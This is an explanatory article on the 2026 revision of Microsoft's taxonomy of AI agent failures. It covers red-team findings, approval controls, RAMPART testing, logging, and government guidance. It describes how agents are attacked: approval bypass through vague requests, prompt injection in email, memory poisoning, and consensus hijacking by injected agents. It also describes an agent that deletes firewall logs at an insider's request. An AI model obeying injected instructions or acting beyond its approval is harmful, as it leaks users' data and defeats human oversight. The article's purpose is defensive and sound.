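In the year before the 2026 revision of the taxonomy, Microsoft's red team exploited bypasses of human approval more consistently than any other failure, at "very high frequency". In several engagements, attacks caused serious harm, such as data theft, even though the system was supposed to ask a person for approval. Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning occurred at "high frequency", often together. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details that the agent had revealed about its own design.

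Microsoft's public summary gives no counts of agents or failures, so "very high frequency" could mean that the testers bypassed approval in half of the agents or in nearly all of them. The testers also chose which failures to try, so even exact counts wouldn't show how often real attackers cause those failures.

The findings allow a rough check on an earlier judgement. In *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), Pete Bryan of Microsoft's red team picked out four categories as "more immediate challenges": agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, human-in-the-loop bypass and memory poisoning. A year later, his team reported the last three as the most frequent failures. Agent compromise wasn't in that group, though the revision moved part of it into the new category of goal hijacking. The result supports the earlier judgement, but Bryan's own team ran the tests and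 may have looked hardest for the failures it expected.

### Making human approval harder to get round

Microsoft responds to the approval findings by asking developers to treat the approval screen as a security control. It recommends five changes:

- Fixed rules decide when the agent must ask, so the model can't skip the request.
- The software splits a combined action into its parts before showing it to the user.
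- The request describes the actual tool calls and doesn't rely on the agent's own description of them.
- Actions that are hard to undo, or that could do widespread damage, need stricter approval.
- The system monitors how often and in what pattern approval requests appear, since a flood of them may mean that someone is trying to wear the user down.

The third change addresses a scenario in the white paper by Bryan and colleagues. A user approves an agent's request to send an email, but the request doesn't show the recipients or the contents. The agent then sends a sensitive document to people who shouldn't have it. A request built from the tool call would have listed the addresses and the attachment.

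The second change partly works against the fourth and fifth, because splitting actions produces more approval requests and tires the user sooner. Stricter approval for the worst actions helps only if the agent asks less often about the rest. For example, an email assistant could move a message to a recoverable folder without asking, but need approval to send a file outside the company. Microsoft doesn't report how much any of these changes reduced the red team's success.

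In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, still recommended human oversight and approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, alongside minimal permissions and continuous monitoring. Approval should probably be combined with other controls in this way, since a user who wrongly approves a payment does less harm if the agent can pay only known suppliers.

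### Tests that run with every change

Developers use the categories as a list of what their tests must cover. Microsoft tells organisations to add all seven new categories to their red team's coverage. It calls four of them mandatory for any agent that handles production data or outside content: visual attacks on computer-use agents, session context contamination, capability disclosure and goal hijacking. Some of these failures develop over several steps and involve the tools and approval screens around the model, so tests of the model alone won't find them.

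A red team usually works for a limited time on one version of an agent. RAMPART turns its findings into tests that developers can run whenever they change the code. A test works as follows:

1. The developer picks a scenario from the threat model, such as an email that contains instructions.
2. A small adapter connects the test to the agent.
3. The framework supplies the attack material and runs the interaction.
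4. Evaluators inspect the tools the agent called and any side effects.
5. The test passes or fails, and a failure can stop the release in the same way as an ordinary bug.

Developers can combine the evaluators' conditions, so a run of the email assistant might count as safe if nothing left the company or if the user had approved that exact message. Microsoft says RAMPART's most mature coverage is of indirect prompt injection, so teams may have to do more of their own work to test for memory poisoning, where the harmful note and its effect can be weeks apart.

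Because models don't always behave the same way, RAMPART can repeat a test and require, say, safe behaviour in at least 80% of runs. The number of runs then matters a lot. If an agent behaves unsafely with probability $p$ in each independent run, and the test tolerates up to $k$ unsafe runs out of $n$, the agent passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

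Suppose an attack's true success rate is 40%, the rate seen in the first test of Microsoft's email assistant. If the assistant must resist the attack in at least 80% of runs to pass, it would pass about one time in six with ten runs, and about 0.2% of the time with 50.

An 80% requirement is also too low when a failure would cause serious harm. If an agent forwards private mail in one out of five attempts, an attacker who sends five independent messages has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. A stricter requirement needs more test runs. After ten safe runs out of ten, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

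Controls in ordinary code are much easier to test. If a function blocks unknown recipients, the developer can call it directly with an unknown address and get the same result every time. The model still needs repeated tests, but fewer of those tests have to show a very low failure rate.

### The email assistant as a worked example

The table applies the three design questions to Microsoft's email assistant and adds a test for each control. All the controls come from the publications discussed so far. The fourth row applies only if the developer has given the assistant an approval step.

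| Failure mode | Condition that allows it | Published control | Test of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | The assistant saves notes from incoming mail without any check | Something outside the assistant approves each memory update | Process mail with a harmless marker instruction and inspect the memory. The marker should be absent without approval. |
| Indirect prompt injection | Strangers' mail enters the context in which the assistant chooses its actions | A quarantined model reads the mail, and the planner handles it only as a variable | Run the same request with clean mail and with test mail. The tools, their order and the recipients should match. |
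| Agent flow manipulation | The model can call every tool during every task | Ordinary code limits the tools available for each kind of task | Ask for a summary of mail that contains a test instruction. The sending tool should be unavailable. |
| Human-in-the-loop bypass | The model decides when to ask and how to describe the action | Fixed rules decide when to ask, and software describes the actual tool call | Start a message to an outside address. The software should hold it and show the real recipient and content. |
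| Session context contamination | One long session contains mail from many senders | The system records the source of each part of the context and monitors unusual accumulation | Fill a test session with claims from a single outside sender. The monitor should raise an alert. |

Every row also needs a test with harmless material, because an assistant that saves nothing would pass the first test and one that never sends mail would pass the third. The tests with harmless material should check that the assistant still remembers a preference the user stated, replies when asked, and handles an ordinary long session without triggering an alert.

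The first and fourth tests show only that the mechanism works. Finding out whether a busy user will read the request would require a study with real people. The second test compares recipients as well as tools because a data-flow attack can leave the sequence of tools unchanged. That comparison would still miss a false bank account number in the body of a message.

A team should also repeat the tests after small changes. When Bryan and colleagues told the assistant to consult its memory more often, the attack's success rate roughly doubled. Few developers would ask for a security review of such a change, but an automated test would probably have revealed the increase, given enough trials to tell the two rates apart.

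### Logs and incidents

After release, the categories help a team decide what to log. To investigate memory poisoning, an analyst needs every memory update and its source, because the session where the agent caused harm may contain no trace of the message that poisoned its memory. To investigate control-flow hijacking, the analyst needs the tool calls in order and the agent's plan, if it had one. Bryan and colleagues also recommend giving each agent its own identity so that the log shows which one acted.

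Even a complete log can fail to reveal an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a procurement agent with access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The actions appear under a trusted identity, so the log looks normal and the organisation notices late. The log would be more useful if it also recorded which tool output or document the agent had just received.

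The logs also need protection. In another of the directorate's scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to clean up the firewall logs too, and the agent deletes them because it has permission to. The guidance therefore recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them. It also warns that agent logs are large and repetitive, which makes important events hard to find.

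Microsoft (2026) sells tools for some of this work. At its Build 2026 conference, it announced general availability of the Agent 365 SDK, a toolkit that lets developers add monitoring and access controls to agents. A registry covers more than 20 types of agents that run on employees' computers, including coding agents. The registry matters because a security team can't investigate an agent it doesn't know about. The audit log of these agents' activity was not yet available in preview.

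After an incident, the team has to reproduce it and check that the fix also stops variants of the attack. Microsoft designed RAMPART partly for this, and the team can keep a test written for an incident to catch the same fault if it returns. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends having a way to restore an earlier, known-good version of an agent. After memory poisoning, the team has to restore the memory too, because an older version of the software would still read the harmful note.

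### How government guidance compares

The Australian guidance is a joint publication by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency among them, lists comprehensive threat modelling among its main recommendations. The guidance sorts risks into five groups:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity.
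- **Design and configuration:** for example, the system checks permissions only when it starts.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or follows an attacker.
- **Structure:** faults spread through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted.

These groups are broader than Microsoft's categories and describe where a risk comes from more than what goes wrong. Memory poisoning has no group or heading of its own, but the agencies mention memory as part of the attack surface and as something to monitor. A developer who wants to know how an agent's memory can fail will learn more from Microsoft's or OWASP's list.

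The two sources largely agree on control flow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to define explicit control flows that keep an agent's planning within authorised goals and actions. They also want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. They don't describe designs such as CaMeL or FIDES, so a developer would still have to choose how to enforce these limits.

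The agencies are more cautious about which agents to build. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler solution would do. Taken literally, this advice would rule out many useful email assistants, since most mailboxes contain something sensitive. Microsoft sells such assistants and concentrates on making them safer.

Their advice on taxonomies is somewhat inconsistent. For threat modelling, they recommend "up-to-date risk taxonomies for agentic AI systems" and name OWASP's generative AI project and MITRE ATLAS as examples. Later they write that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models focus on model weaknesses and may miss attacks unique to agents. OWASP's separate list for agents is probably where a team following this advice should start, but it appears only in the further reading.

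A taxonomy can also expose problems in recommended controls. The agencies suggest having several agents jointly approve moderately risky actions, and adding a person for the riskiest. But Bryan and colleagues, under "agent injection", describe an attacker who adds ten agents to a system that decides by consensus and so controls every vote. A team that uses group approval therefore also needs to control who can add agents. The guidance covers this separately, through a registry of trusted identities.

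### Do taxonomies make agents safer?

A shared vocabulary makes it easier to pass on what testers learn. According to Microsoft, an attack that works against one agent often works against another with minor changes, but the lessons tend to stay in the first agent's report. If that report names the category of failure, developers of other agents can check their own systems for the same condition. The agencies also call for shared threat taxonomies across industries. A shared vocabulary helps less when taxonomies use similar names for different things, as Microsoft's and OWASP's do with goal hijacking.

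Teams may tick off the categories in any such list without thinking about them. Microsoft calls its taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist", and its announcement of the AI lifecycle also warns against checking off requirements mechanically. But Microsoft also calls some categories mandatory for testing, and a busy team could satisfy that with one easy test for each. Recording the condition, the control, the number of runs and the result would make a weak test easier to spot. The same problem affects the government guidance, which recommends over a hundred practices and gives little indication of which matter most.

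Categories also go out of date. OpenClaw was released in the little over a year between the two versions of Microsoft's taxonomy, and within 48 hours more than 2,100 agents had been built with it. Reviewers later found 336 malicious plugins in its marketplace. The 2025 entry on compromised tools covered part of this problem, but a team still had to recognise that a plugin's plain-language description could be as dangerous as its code. Microsoft calls the taxonomy a "living document" that it will keep updating, but an update doesn't correct old design reviews, so teams need to revisit them when a new version appears.

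The taxonomy also does not rank its categories by risk. A full review could require about a hundred answers, because there are up to 34 categories with three questions each, and a small team will want to know where to start. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* includes setting priorities in threat modelling, which leaves the ranking to each team. This is reasonable, because the same failure can be trivial in one agent and disastrous in another. Prompt injection may produce a bad summary in an assistant that can only summarise mail, but it may cost a lot of money in one that makes payments.

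To set priorities, the agencies suggest classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For the email assistant, sending mail outside the company and saving a lasting rule would rank near the top, and drafting a reply for the user to read would rank near the bottom. The team could then start with the failure categories that lead to the highest-ranked actions. The red team's findings are a reasonable guide to likelihood, even though they lack counts.

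Failure mode and effects analysis usually examines a system part by part, but the agencies argue that many security risks in agents come from interactions between parts that each work as intended. For example, an attack succeeded against a multi-agent system even though every agent ran CaMeL. The agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the losses to avoid and asks how control actions across the whole system could lead to them. Microsoft's taxonomy includes some interactions, such as agent flow manipulation and inter-agent trust escalation, but a team that discusses each category separately could still miss a combination. Memory poisoning and prompt injection, at least, are better discussed together.

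Bryan and colleagues accept that their taxonomy isn't exhaustive. It also leaves out failures that agents inherit from their underlying models, unless being part of an agent adds something new to the failure. A team therefore needs a separate list of model failures, and an agent may still be unsafe after the team has worked through every row of the taxonomy.

Neither Microsoft nor the six agencies offer evidence that teams using a taxonomy build agents that fail less often. Microsoft's red-team findings can't show whether they do, because they don't compare agents designed with and without the taxonomy. Even that comparison could mislead, since teams that use a taxonomy may be more careful in other ways. A better test would be to have similar teams design the same agent, with half of them chosen at random to use the taxonomy. Testers who don't know which teams used it would then attack the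 agents. They would also need to try failures that aren't in the taxonomy, to find out whether using it makes teams overlook them.
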